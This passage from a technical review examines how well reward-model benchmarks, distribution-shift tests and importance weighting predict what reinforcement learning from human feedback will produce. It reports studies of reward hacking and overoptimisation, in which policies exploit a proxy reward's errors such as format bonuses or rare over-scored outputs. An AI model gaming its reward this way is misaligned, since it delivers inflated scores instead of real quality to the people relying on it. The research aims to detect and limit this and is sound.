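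Human votes are a better gold reward than another model's scores, but the policies were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The reward models ranked responses from the starting policy and did not score what the policies produced later. The sample is also small. With nine policies, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

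In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran separate checks for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which lowers the risk that a reward model has already trained on them. In most areas, the reward model has to pick one good response out of four. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

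For the best-of-n check, the team drew 16 responses to each prompt from the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 and had 113 reward models choose among them. The prompts came from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The reward models' average scores on the benchmark and on these tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The mathematics part of the benchmark predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

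The PPO check used 17 reward models and the same Tulu model as the starting policy. That model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which were built from a different version of Llama than the policy, often failed to improve the policy at all. A reward model trained on prompts unlike those used for PPO also did worse, though the effect was smaller. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model rather than download the reward model itself.

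This comparison can show only a limited amount about overoptimisation, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint (saved version of the policy) found during training for each reward model, over a range of settings. If the policy improved and then deteriorated, the reported score comes from before the decline. Two reward models can therefore score equally well even if further training with one of them would have ruined the policy.

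### Test pairs that track overoptimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to build that decline into the evaluation. They used mathematics problems, where the correctness of the final answer can serve as the gold reward. For each of 14 reward models, they plotted proxy and gold reward against distance from the starting policy under best-of-n, up to n = 1,024, and fitted the parabola from the 2022 scaling laws to each curve. Their "degree of overoptimisation" is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve. It predicted PPO results fairly well, with r² (the share of variation that a straight line accounts for) above 0.7.

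Measuring this quantity takes more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so the team looked for small test sets that would give nearly the same ranking. They compared 16 designs. The table shows how well five of them tracked the degree of overoptimisation for one of the two policies, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.

| Preferred responses | Rejected responses | How the test counts success | r² |
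|---|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from a GPT-4 base model | Preferred one scores higher | 0.03 |
| One solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | Preferred one scores higher | 0.82 |
| Three stylistic versions of one solution | Three stylistic versions of one solution | Average over all nine pairs | 0.41 |
| Three from different models | Three from different models | Average over all nine pairs | 0.89 |
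| Three from different models | Three from different models | Every preferred one beats every rejected one | 0.94 |

The top row is the mathematics section of the first RewardBench. Its human solutions average 219 tokens (word fragments), about half the length of the machine-written ones, and the GPT-4 base model's output tends to ramble. A reward model can sort such pairs by length or style without checking the mathematics. When the preferred and rejected responses look alike, it has to detect the mistake.

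The design that tracked overoptimisation most closely, with an r² near 0.9, had an r² of only 0.74 for PPO, while another design exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law (a measure loses its value once people optimise for it) and recommend using the degree of overoptimisation to check a benchmark rather than as the goal. With only 14 reward models, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The overoptimisation measure also comes from best-of-n curves, so a benchmark tuned to match it inherits the limits of best-of-n as a stand-in for training.

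In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied training in which developers repeatedly collect new preferences and retrain the reward model. They compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards instead of only their means, which can expose a small group of badly over-scored outputs that barely changes the mean. But the two distributions can be identical even when the proxy gives its high scores to the wrong outputs, so the evaluator still has to compare the scores output by output. Comparing distributions also requires samples from a policy that has already trained, so it can be used to monitor training but not to forecast it.

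### Why an accurate reward can train a policy slowly

Razin and colleagues offer one reason why a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better model. In reinforcement learning, a response becomes more likely if its reward is above the average for that prompt, and the size of the increase depends on how far above. If a reward model gives every good response 0.501 and every bad one 0.500, its accuracy is 100%, but the difference in reward is too small for the model being trained to learn much from it.

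Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the spread by the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn responses. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance under the starting policy)^(−1/3)

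A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound holds for both the gold reward and the proxy, and for any model that generates text one token at a time. When the variance is low, the gradient (the direction and size of the update) is close to zero. Razin and colleagues show that its rates of change are also small, so training can't quickly escape the flat region.

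Multiplying all the scores by a constant increases their variance without adding information, so the team put all reward models on a common scale. That does not remove the problem, because a reward model can still give widely different scores to rare responses and nearly equal scores to likely ones.

A reward model can therefore be right for one policy and wrong for another. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to an excellent response A, a second gives a high score only to an equally excellent response B, and each gives the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes produces A but almost never B will learn quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second. The order reverses for a policy that sometimes produces B but almost never A, so a ranking of the reward models that ignores the policy can't be correct for both policies.

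In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model against six reward models, using a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. For five of the six, they varied the share of preference pairs that came from the policy itself. They made the sixth by squeezing the gold reward's scores together while keeping their order, so that it had perfect accuracy and low variance.

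That sixth model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Six reward models is a small sample, and including one with perfect accuracy and deliberately low variance lowers the correlation for accuracy, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge.

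During the first passes through the data, training on one proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. Reward variance therefore predicts how quickly a reward moves the policy, but not whether the reward is safe to optimise. A policy that moves quickly will also reach the reward's errors sooner, and a reward that barely moves the policy may look harmless only because the run was short.

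Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring response regardless of the gaps between scores, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This helps explain why Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation for best-of-n and a weak one for PPO.

### Errors that help, hurt or make no difference

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, take the argument from the reward's spread to its individual mistakes. They analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt and a fixed list of outputs. Each output has a logit, a number that the model converts into a probability. If the outputs are unrelated to one another, training changes the logit of output y at the rate

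π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

where π(y) is the output's current probability. An output therefore needs both a good score and a reasonable starting probability to grow quickly.

One of their examples has five outputs. The best has a gold reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. Three bad ones, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0, so each output's logit initially changes at a rate equal to its probability times its reward, which is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best output and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the mediocre one. The mediocre output gains most of the probability, the best one becomes rarer at first, and progress stalls for a long time.

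If the proxy instead wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the average reward falls to −0.9. The best output's logit then grows at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 while every other logit shrinks, so training moves directly towards the best output. Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error, and prove that the time it saves can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough. The benefit depends on the two outputs being sufficiently different, because if they share features, moving towards the mediocre output may also help the policy reach the best one.

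Benign errors have little effect on training. Training generally makes an output less likely if it scores below the policy's average, and a score that is far too low has much the same effect as one that is slightly too low. Shang and colleagues also class errors on very improbable outputs as benign, although their theorem covers only a limited training time.

A reward can make two kinds of harmful error. It can score a bad output above the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. It can also score a bad output above the average but below the best one, which can slow training, as the mediocre output did in the example. Ordinary accuracy doesn't count this second kind as an error, because the reward still ranks the best output above the bad one.

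To use these categories in a benchmark, Shang and colleagues changed when an item counts as correct. Ordinary accuracy requires every rejected response to score below the preferred one. Their harm-aware accuracy requires every rejected response to score below either the preferred response or the policy's average reward on that prompt, whichever is higher, with the average estimated from ten samples. When the average is 3, an item whose preferred response scores 1 and whose rejected response scores 2 now counts as correct. If those scores are 4 and 5 instead, the item is still an error.

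When the reward model scores an excellent preferred response below average, the policy loses a chance to learn it, but under this condition harm-aware accuracy may not count the low score as a mistake.

They tested the measure with 13 public reward models and four small language models. They ran each combination three times and again used ArmoRM as the gold reward. The table gives Spearman correlations with the gain in gold reward, calculated from their published results and rounded to one decimal place.

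| Starting policy | Accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 3 base, 1.7 billion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Harm-aware accuracy did better for the two Llama models and made almost no difference for the others. For Qwen, the two measures were nearly identical for every reward model, probably because the average response of a model without instruction training scores so low that few rejected responses fall below it. Giving more weight to responses the policy is likely to produce did not consistently help.

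With 13 reward models, chance produces a correlation beyond ±0.56 about one time in 20, so the improvement for the Llama models is suggestive at best. Many of the differences between reward models were also small. Nine of the 13 raised Qwen's gold reward by between 2.18 and 2.21 points, so no benchmark should be expected to rank those nine correctly.

RewardBench 2 ranked the reward models less accurately than the training prompts did for all four policies, and almost backwards for OLMo. Shang and colleagues relabelled the benchmark with the same gold reward, so disagreement over what counts as a good response can't explain this. They attribute the result to the difference in prompts, which is plausible because a reward model's errors on safety questions or trick instructions may have little to do with its errors on the requests that the policy trains on. But the responses differed too. RewardBench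 2 takes them from 20 models, and its makers produced some by asking for subtle factual errors or by altering the question, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the prompts from that of the responses.

The choice of gold reward mattered even more. Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment for the smaller Llama model, this time with a gold reward from the Skywork series. Calculated in the same way, the correlation rose to 0.8 for ordinary accuracy and 0.9 for harm-aware accuracy. Five of the 13 proxies came from the same series, and they gave the five largest gains. A benchmark can thus seem to predict training results very well when its labels, the final evaluation and several of the competing reward models have a common origin.

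### What such a benchmark can rank

A single accuracy figure can leave out how much a reward model's effect varies between the policies it trains. One reward model in these experiments, a 1.8-billion-parameter model from the InternLM series, ranked 82.8% of the pairs from the training prompts correctly, a middling result. For OLMo, it produced the largest gain of all 13 reward models. But the gold reward fell by 1.0 point for Qwen and by 1.9 points for the smaller Llama model. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama policy to the untrained one in only 0.9% of comparisons.

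Harm-aware accuracy was almost the same for OLMo (85.4%), where this reward model did best, and for the smaller Llama model (85.0%), where it did worst, so it did not reveal the danger.

This reward model's score of only 39.0 on RewardBench 2 would have been a warning. Of the 13 reward models, only RM-Gemma-2B scored lower, at 30.6. Excluding both would have avoided the two collapses, but it would also have ruled out the second-best reward model for OLMo and for the larger Llama model. This fits the PPO results of Malik and colleagues, in which low benchmark scores were somewhat informative but differences among the better reward models carried almost no information.

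Reward-model benchmarks are therefore a reasonable way to choose a reward for best-of-n sampling and to discard weak candidates before training. They do not reliably rank the remaining candidates for reinforcement learning, and they do not identify the outputs that training will exploit. A developer can make the comparison more relevant by using the training prompts, choosing a reward model built from the same model family as the policy, and measuring how far apart it scores the policy's own responses. The final choice still requires training runs with several candidates, and these need to continue past the early gains because a short trial favours the reward that changes the policy fastest.

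## Do distribution-shift benchmarks cover the shift that training causes?

A reward-model benchmark uses one fixed set of responses, while training keeps producing new ones. One way to improve the benchmark is to test on data that differ from what the model learned from. Researchers have long done this for image and text classifiers, and more recently for reward models. Whether such a test is informative about the shift that training causes depends on how its designers chose the new data.

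### Held-out hospitals, years and reviewers

Distribution-shift benchmarks usually use data that fall into natural groups, called domains. Researchers train a model on some domains, test it on others and measure the loss in accuracy. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) contains ten datasets of this kind. The domain of a tissue image is the hospital it came from, and the domain of a product review is the customer who wrote it. Languages or writing styles can also be domains.

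Each domain d has a fixed distribution P_d, and the training and test data are two mixtures of these distributions:

P_train = Σ a_d · P_d and P_test = Σ b_d · P_d

The benchmark designers choose how much weight each part of the data gets in training and testing. A hospital that supplies only test images has a training weight of zero. In the dataset of online comments, every demographic group appears in training, but some are rare, and the test score is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst.

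| Task | What the test changes | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing code | New repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

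Part of a drop in performance may have causes other than the shift. In a dataset of wheat fields, for example, the plants stand closer together in some regions, which makes them harder for any model to count. So where possible, Koh and colleagues trained a second model partly on the test domains and compared the two models on the same test data. The satellite figures come from such a comparison, but the hospital figures do not.

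Koh and colleagues also chose datasets with large drops in performance and left out several real shifts that did little harm, such as driving scenes from new locations. WILDS therefore shows that a change of domain can hurt performance, but not how often it does. Koh and colleagues also warn that robustness to one shift need not carry over to another. For example, models that perform well on corrupted images may still fail on images from a new dataset.

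### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that these drops are often very regular. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. They first stretched both axes with the function Φ⁻¹, which converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For many shifts the models then lay close to a straight line:

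Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for instance, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data would have 78% on new data, and one with 95% would have 87%. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation across 1,060 models and two versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and for 98.4% on the satellite images. Simple methods such as logistic regression lay on the same line as deep networks. Longer training or more data moved a model along the line but not off it.

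This pattern does not hold for every shift, so evaluators cannot assume that models ranked on familiar data will keep the same order elsewhere. On the tumour images, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The pattern also failed for images with added Gaussian noise and for one way of dividing a set of wildlife photographs. Evaluators therefore have to check whether it holds for each shift, using labelled data from the shifted distribution.

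A more basic problem is that a reward model used in training helps to create its own test set, because the policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly. All the models in one of these plots were tested on the same new test set, but two reward models can lead the same starting policy to quite different outputs. Nobody has either set of outputs until training has run.

### The same meaning in different words

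*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to items from the first RewardBench, each meant to preserve which response is better. Some put quotation marks around the text or spaces around the punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise by adding typos, paraphrasing with a language model, or translating from English to Spanish and back five times. Others are specific to a subject, such as renaming the variables in a program.

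Ten leading reward models ranked responses less accurately on Wu and colleagues' altered version of a benchmark, sometimes doing worse than chance. In the original mathematics items, the preferred solution always puts its final answer in a box and the rejected one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the formats reduced accuracy in one case from above 95% to 73%, so some of the original score had come from recognising the format.

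They then trained one reward model in the standard way and another with a penalty for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard model, original → transformed | Model with penalty, original → transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

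The penalty made every drop in accuracy smaller. On safety, though, the drop shrank only because the penalised model started with lower accuracy, and the standard model was still more accurate on the transformed items. So the size of the drop is a poor summary on its own. The penalty had some benefit in use, as outputs obtained with the penalised model won up to 59% of comparisons with outputs from the standard one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same transformations to compare training methods for reward models built on Gemma and Qwen.

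Ranking accuracy can miss a flaw that training would exploit, because most of the transformations change both responses in the same way. If a reward model adds 3 points to any response in quotation marks, both responses gain 3 points, their order stays the same, and the reward model passes. But a policy in training can put quotation marks around its own answers, and with β = 1 the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of the quoted version by about 20. Wu and colleagues also looked at changes in the raw scores, which would reveal such a bonus and are more relevant to training. They wrote the transformations by hand, without reference to any particular reward model, and expect larger drops from inputs found by searching for ways to break a specific one.

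### Judges trained on another model's answers

Several studies from 2026 go further and check rewards against the policies those rewards train. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge mathematical solutions. They made three versions, each trained on solutions from a different source. Each version became more accurate on held-out solutions from its own source. They then used each judge to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy.

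| Judge used to train the policy | Policy's average score on five mathematics contests |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2 |
| Judge without fine-tuning | 41.9 |
| Judge fine-tuned on a Llama model's solutions | 41.1 |
| Judge fine-tuned on a larger Qwen model's solutions | 40.4 |
| Judge fine-tuned on the starting policy's solutions | 43.4 |

All the judges improved the policy. But a judge fine-tuned on another model's solutions improved it no more than the judge without fine-tuning, despite having higher validation accuracy. The contests are small, so differences of one or two points could be chance. The most successful judge had learned from the starting policy, so it was matched to the policy at the start of training but not necessarily at the end.

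In a second experiment in the same work, Aggarwal and colleagues tested programs and models that check whether an answer is equivalent to a reference answer, using 168 human-labelled items. A small fine-tuned model, general-verifier, matched the labels on 83% of them, and a rule-based program, math-verify, matched on 6%. The second figure is low because the team had selected items on which math-verify disagreed with a strong language model. They then trained a policy on problems with complicated answers. Its average score across several benchmarks rose from 13.3 to 16.3 when it was trained with math-verify and fell to 9.5 when it was trained with general-verifier. On the 168 items, the fine-tuned verifiers mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. Such errors would more likely slow training than reverse it, so the policy may have reached verifier errors that the test did not contain.

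*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, gives a milder example. Of the preference datasets its developers compared, HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap in score between preferred and rejected responses. But when the policy wrote the responses to HelpSteer3's prompts, the reward model had trouble scoring them consistently.

### A judge followed through 25,600 samples

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy using a judge's output as the reward. The judge gives the probability that a mathematical answer is correct. They measured the judge throughout the training run and checked all 25,600 training samples against an answer key that the judge never saw.

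The main measure was calibration error. Answers are sorted into ten bands by the judge's probability, and the error is the average gap between each band's mean probability and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in the band. If a judge has an error of zero, about 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 are correct.

Before training, Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted the judge on 1,024 answers from four other models, then left it fixed. They did the same with a second judge, built on the same language model, whose probability comes from that model's next-word prediction. On the answers used for the adjustment, the calibration errors were similar, at 0.048 for the first judge and 0.062 for the second. On the policy's own answers during training, they were 0.074 and 0.141. The small difference on other models' answers therefore gave little indication of the gap during training.

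Neither judge showed signs of reward hacking. The better judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run. Accuracy on a held-out set rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as when the answer key was used as the reward.

When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge became overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when 17% were. The share of wrong answers that it accepted stayed at 9–10%, so the policy does not seem to have learned to exploit the judge. The harder problems more likely caused the overconfidence, and an evaluator could have tested for that in advance.

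These results come from one run per reward, on mathematics alone. The authors' company, FuturixAI, built the judge. The main runs lasted only 100 steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a longer run in which a model earned separate points for searching, citing sources and following a format. Reward and held-out accuracy rose together at first, so an early check would have found no problem. After roughly a thousand steps, the reward was about 0.50, but the share of answers that exactly matched the reference had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

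Other teams update the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, raised a reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3% this way, but only to 76.5% when they froze the policy. They argue that the difference arises because optimisation leads the policy to outputs the reward model misjudges, but their proof assumes that this happens, and fixed benchmarks cannot measure it. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, likewise report higher accuracy on a fixed test set after such updates.

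### Why the direction of the shift matters

Let e(y) be 1 if the reward misjudges output y, and 0 otherwise. When the distribution of outputs changes from p to q, the reward's error rate changes by

Σ ( q(y) − p(y) ) · e(y)

The increase is at most the total variation distance between p and q, which is the total probability gained by the outputs that became more common. It reaches that limit only if the reward misjudges every output that gained probability and none that lost it. Switching to a new hospital is unlikely to produce an increase near the limit, because the hospital stains and photographs tissue differently for reasons unrelated to the classifier, so some misjudged images become more common and others rarer.

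Training can reach the limit exactly. When the tilt raised the flaw from one in 10,000 outputs to 69% of outputs, every other response became rarer, so the total variation distance and the rise in the error rate were both 0.69.

A tilt normally favours real quality as well as errors. For the general case, let r be the proxy reward and g the gold reward, so that r − g is the over-score. As the KL penalty weakens and 1/β grows, the average over-score changes at the rate

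d E[r − g] / d(1/β) = Cov(r − g, r)

where the average and the covariance are taken over the current policy's outputs. If the errors are uncorrelated with true quality under the starting policy, the covariance there equals the variance of the errors. The average over-score then begins to rise as soon as optimisation starts. The rate can be negative if the reward gives good answers too little credit, so over-scoring does not have to grow in every run.

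A benchmark's designers choose its test set without looking at r, so nothing pushes the test set towards outputs that r scores too highly. The benchmark's shift may still be larger than the one in a short training run, and the loss of 23 percentage points at the new hospital was severe. But making a benchmark's shift larger does not make it more like the shift that training causes.

### What a shift benchmark can rule out

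Distribution-shift benchmarks do not cover the shift that training causes, and none of these studies used one to predict a failure before a training run. The benchmarks are still useful for rejecting rewards that depend on superficial features. If swapping two answer formats reverses a reward model's preferences, the developer has found a weakness that a policy could exploit, and can repair it before training.

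Distribution-shift benchmarks also cover changes in the prompts well. After Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted their judge on mathematics, its calibration error on code was 0.142. Refitting it with 100 labelled programs reduced the error to 0.090. A developer who knows which tasks training will use can run the same check before training starts.

A good benchmark result is much weaker evidence than a bad one, particularly if it comes from rankings of other models' outputs. Raw scores on the starting policy's own outputs are more informative. Labelling fresh samples during the run can reveal a growing gap between the reward and the labels, but only once it has begun. A test set could represent the trained policy in advance only if it gave extra weight to outputs that the reward scores highly.

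## Can samples from the starting model be reweighted to represent the trained one?

Importance weighting keeps the old sample but gives more weight to the outputs that training will favour. The evaluator samples from the starting policy, scores each output with the gold reward, and multiplies each score by the ratio of the output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. Unlike best-of-n, this method takes account of how far apart the proxy's scores are.

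### Counting some samples more than others

Let p be the starting policy, q the trained one, and f(y) whatever the evaluator wants to average, such as the gold reward, or 1 for a flawed output and 0 for any other. Then

Σ q(y) · f(y) = Σ p(y) · w(y) · f(y), with w(y) = q(y) / p(y)

The left side is an average over the trained policy's outputs, and the right side is a weighted average over the starting policy's. They are equal as long as p gives some probability to everything q can produce, which is true of language models. The evaluator can therefore estimate the left side by averaging w(y) · f(y) over n samples from p.

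Before training, there is no q to query. The tilt formula gives the weight as exp(r(y)/β)/Z, but the constant Z is unknown. The self-normalised estimator gets round this by dividing by the sum of the weights, so that Z cancels:

estimate = Σ w(yᵢ) · f(yᵢ) / Σ w(yᵢ)

Reweighting needs only the starting policy, the proxy's scores, the gold labels and a value of β, so it can forecast the ideal end point of a training run that has not begun. If a flaw occurs once in 10,000 outputs and the proxy over-scores it by 10β, a sample of 30,000 outputs contains three flawed ones on average. Each of these has a weight of 22,026 (e^10) and every other output has a weight of 1, so the estimated share of flawed outputs is 66,079 / 96,076, or 69%, which is the correct figure for the optimised policy.

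As β shrinks towards zero, the highest-scoring output takes all the weight, and the estimate turns into the result of best-of-n.

### How many samples the weighted ones are worth

A weighted average can depend on very few outputs. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

ESS = ( Σ w(yᵢ) )² / Σ w(yᵢ)²

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and falls to about 1 when a single output has nearly all the weight. In the sample with three flawed outputs it is 6.3, so 30,000 outputs are worth about six. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes the link between the effective sample size and the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions. If the weights are scaled to average 1, the effective sample size is about n divided by the average squared weight, and that average is one plus the divergence.

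Reweighting works less well for long outputs. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the weight on a text is the product of the ratios between the two models' probabilities for each token. Suppose the trained model makes each sampled token either 10% more likely or 10% less likely, with even chances. The average squared ratio is 1.01 per token, so the average squared weight is 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. A thousand samples then have an effective sample size of about 370 for the short outputs and less than one for the long ones, even though the two models differ little at any single token.

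Reinforcement learning algorithms use the same ratios, but only between a policy and its recent predecessor. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, PPO typically clips these ratios to keep each update small. An evaluator who wants to look ahead to the end of training needs ratios that cover all the updates at once.

### The sample size grows exponentially with KL divergence

How large a sample does the evaluator need? Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions the answer is roughly

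n ≈ exp( KL(q ‖ p) )

The average log-weight under q is the KL divergence. If the log-weights cluster around this average, a typical output of q is about exp(KL) times less likely under p than under q, so the evaluator has to draw about exp(KL) samples from p to find outputs like it. More exactly, if s is the typical spread of the log-weights under q, multiplying exp(KL) by exp(s) several times gives a large enough sample size, and dividing it by exp(s) several times gives one that is too small.

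The formula gives about 370 samples at 5.9 nats, the nominal divergence of best-of-1,000, and about 10¹³ at 30 nats. For the final summarisation policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained, at 14 and 18 nats, it gives about 1.2 million and 66 million. Best-of-n needs only about 2.7 times (e times) as many samples as reweighting to reach the same nominal divergence, so reweighting hardly extends the range that best-of-n covers.

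In the example with 10% changes, doubling the length from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens doubles the divergence from 5 to 10 nats, which squares the number of samples needed, from about 150 to 22,000. An estimate based on the effective sample size would be far higher, because it depends on the variance of the weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this variance often exaggerates the number of samples needed.

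When the weights come from the tilt formula, Z differs between prompts, so the evaluator has to estimate it separately for each one, and the requirement applies to every prompt.

### A perfect diagnostic and a wrong estimate

The exp(KL) rule underestimates how many samples are needed to find the rare flaw. The optimised policy is 5.7 nats from the starting one, so the rule gives about 300 samples, but that many from the starting model will almost certainly include no flawed output. The log-weights are 8.8 for the flawed output and −1.2 for the rest, so they don't cluster around their average.

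Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for estimating the probability of a particular event. The number of samples needed then depends on the divergence between the starting policy and the trained policy restricted to that event. For a single output with a starting probability of 1 in 10,000, this divergence is log 10,000, so the evaluator needs on the order of 10,000 samples, however strong the tilt is. If the reward over-scores a flawed output of this kind by 7β, the policy moves by only 0.59 nats and exp(KL) is less than 2. But the flawed output then makes up 9.9% of the trained policy's outputs, and a sample of 1,000 from the starting policy misses it nine times in ten.

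The evaluator may get no warning of this, as the table shows for an over-score of 10β. The true share is 69% throughout.

| Sample size | Flawed outputs in the sample | Chance of such a sample | Effective sample size | Estimated share of flawed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 90% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9% | 1.1 | 96% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 5% | 30,000 | 0% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 22% | 6.3 | 69% |

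If the sample doesn't contain the flawed output, every output in it has the same proxy reward. The weights are then equal, and the effective sample size is at its maximum, the number of outputs sampled. The effective sample size is very low in the one row where the estimate is right.

Other diagnostics can miss the same problem. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) defines a version of the effective sample size based on KL divergence, which also equals n whenever the weights are equal. Chatterjee and Diaconis prefer the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and suggest a threshold such as 1%. In a single sample of 1,000 without the flaw, that share is 0.1%. Repeated sampling would eventually expose the problem, but only because it draws more outputs. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample to their own diagnostic that closely resembles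 this case, in which the starting distribution is uniform over N points and the target puts just over half its probability on one of them.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) state in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that if an event has probability a under the distribution that supplies the samples, an estimate from n samples is exactly zero with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. Better weights can't reduce this probability, because it doesn't depend on the weights. They also replace the exp(KL) rule with an exact condition. The ratio of the estimate to the true probability converges to 1 if and only if the weights of typical examples of the event, divided by the event's true probability, become negligible compared with n.

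### Measuring a reward model's errors where its scores are high

The same weights can change whether a reward model counts as accurate. Higuchi and colleagues weight each squared error by exp(reward/β), so errors count most in the region the tilt will reach. For the flaw that the proxy over-scores by 10β, with β = 0.05, weighting by the proxy's own scores raises the average squared error from 0.000025 to 0.17.

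The choice of reward used to compute the weights matters. Weights based on the true reward leave this flaw as rare as before or make it rarer, so the weighted error stays tiny. Higuchi and colleagues analyse both choices, taking weights from either the observed reward labels or a fixed proxy. They bound how much true reward the policy loses through errors in the learned reward. Apart from constants, the bound is the weighted root-mean-square error divided by β and multiplied by a coverage factor, which is large when the weighted data barely cover the policies between the ideal one and the learned one. With true-reward weights, the coverage factor would have to account for the flaw.

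The fixed proxy is closer to practice, but it loosens the bound by an amount that can grow quickly as β falls, because the weights may concentrate on a narrow region that the proxy happens to score highly. In both cases, the part of the bound that comes from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

These guarantees apply to a mathematical model in which the inputs are normally distributed vectors, the true reward is a polynomial function of a single direction and has a maximum, and the optimiser reaches the ideal tilt exactly within a restricted region. The analysis gives a reason to weight errors exponentially, but it does not provide an error bar for a language model.

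### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

Ackermann and colleagues reweight old comparisons to suit the current policy. For each response in a comparison, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the old one, then multiply the two ratios to get the weight. The prompts and the annotators' preferences follow the same distribution under both policies, so their probabilities cancel.

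With enough comparisons, the reweighted reward model provably approaches the best reward model of its type for the current policy's outputs. The proof assumes that the developer knows how likely the starting policy was to produce each response, and that the weights and the loss are bounded. The error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, so making that weight ten times larger means the same guarantee requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. The proof does not show that a policy trained on the corrected reward will be optimal.

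Exact weights would have been far too unstable for their language models, so they raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns 10 trillion into 1.03. The old comparisons therefore counted almost equally in these experiments.

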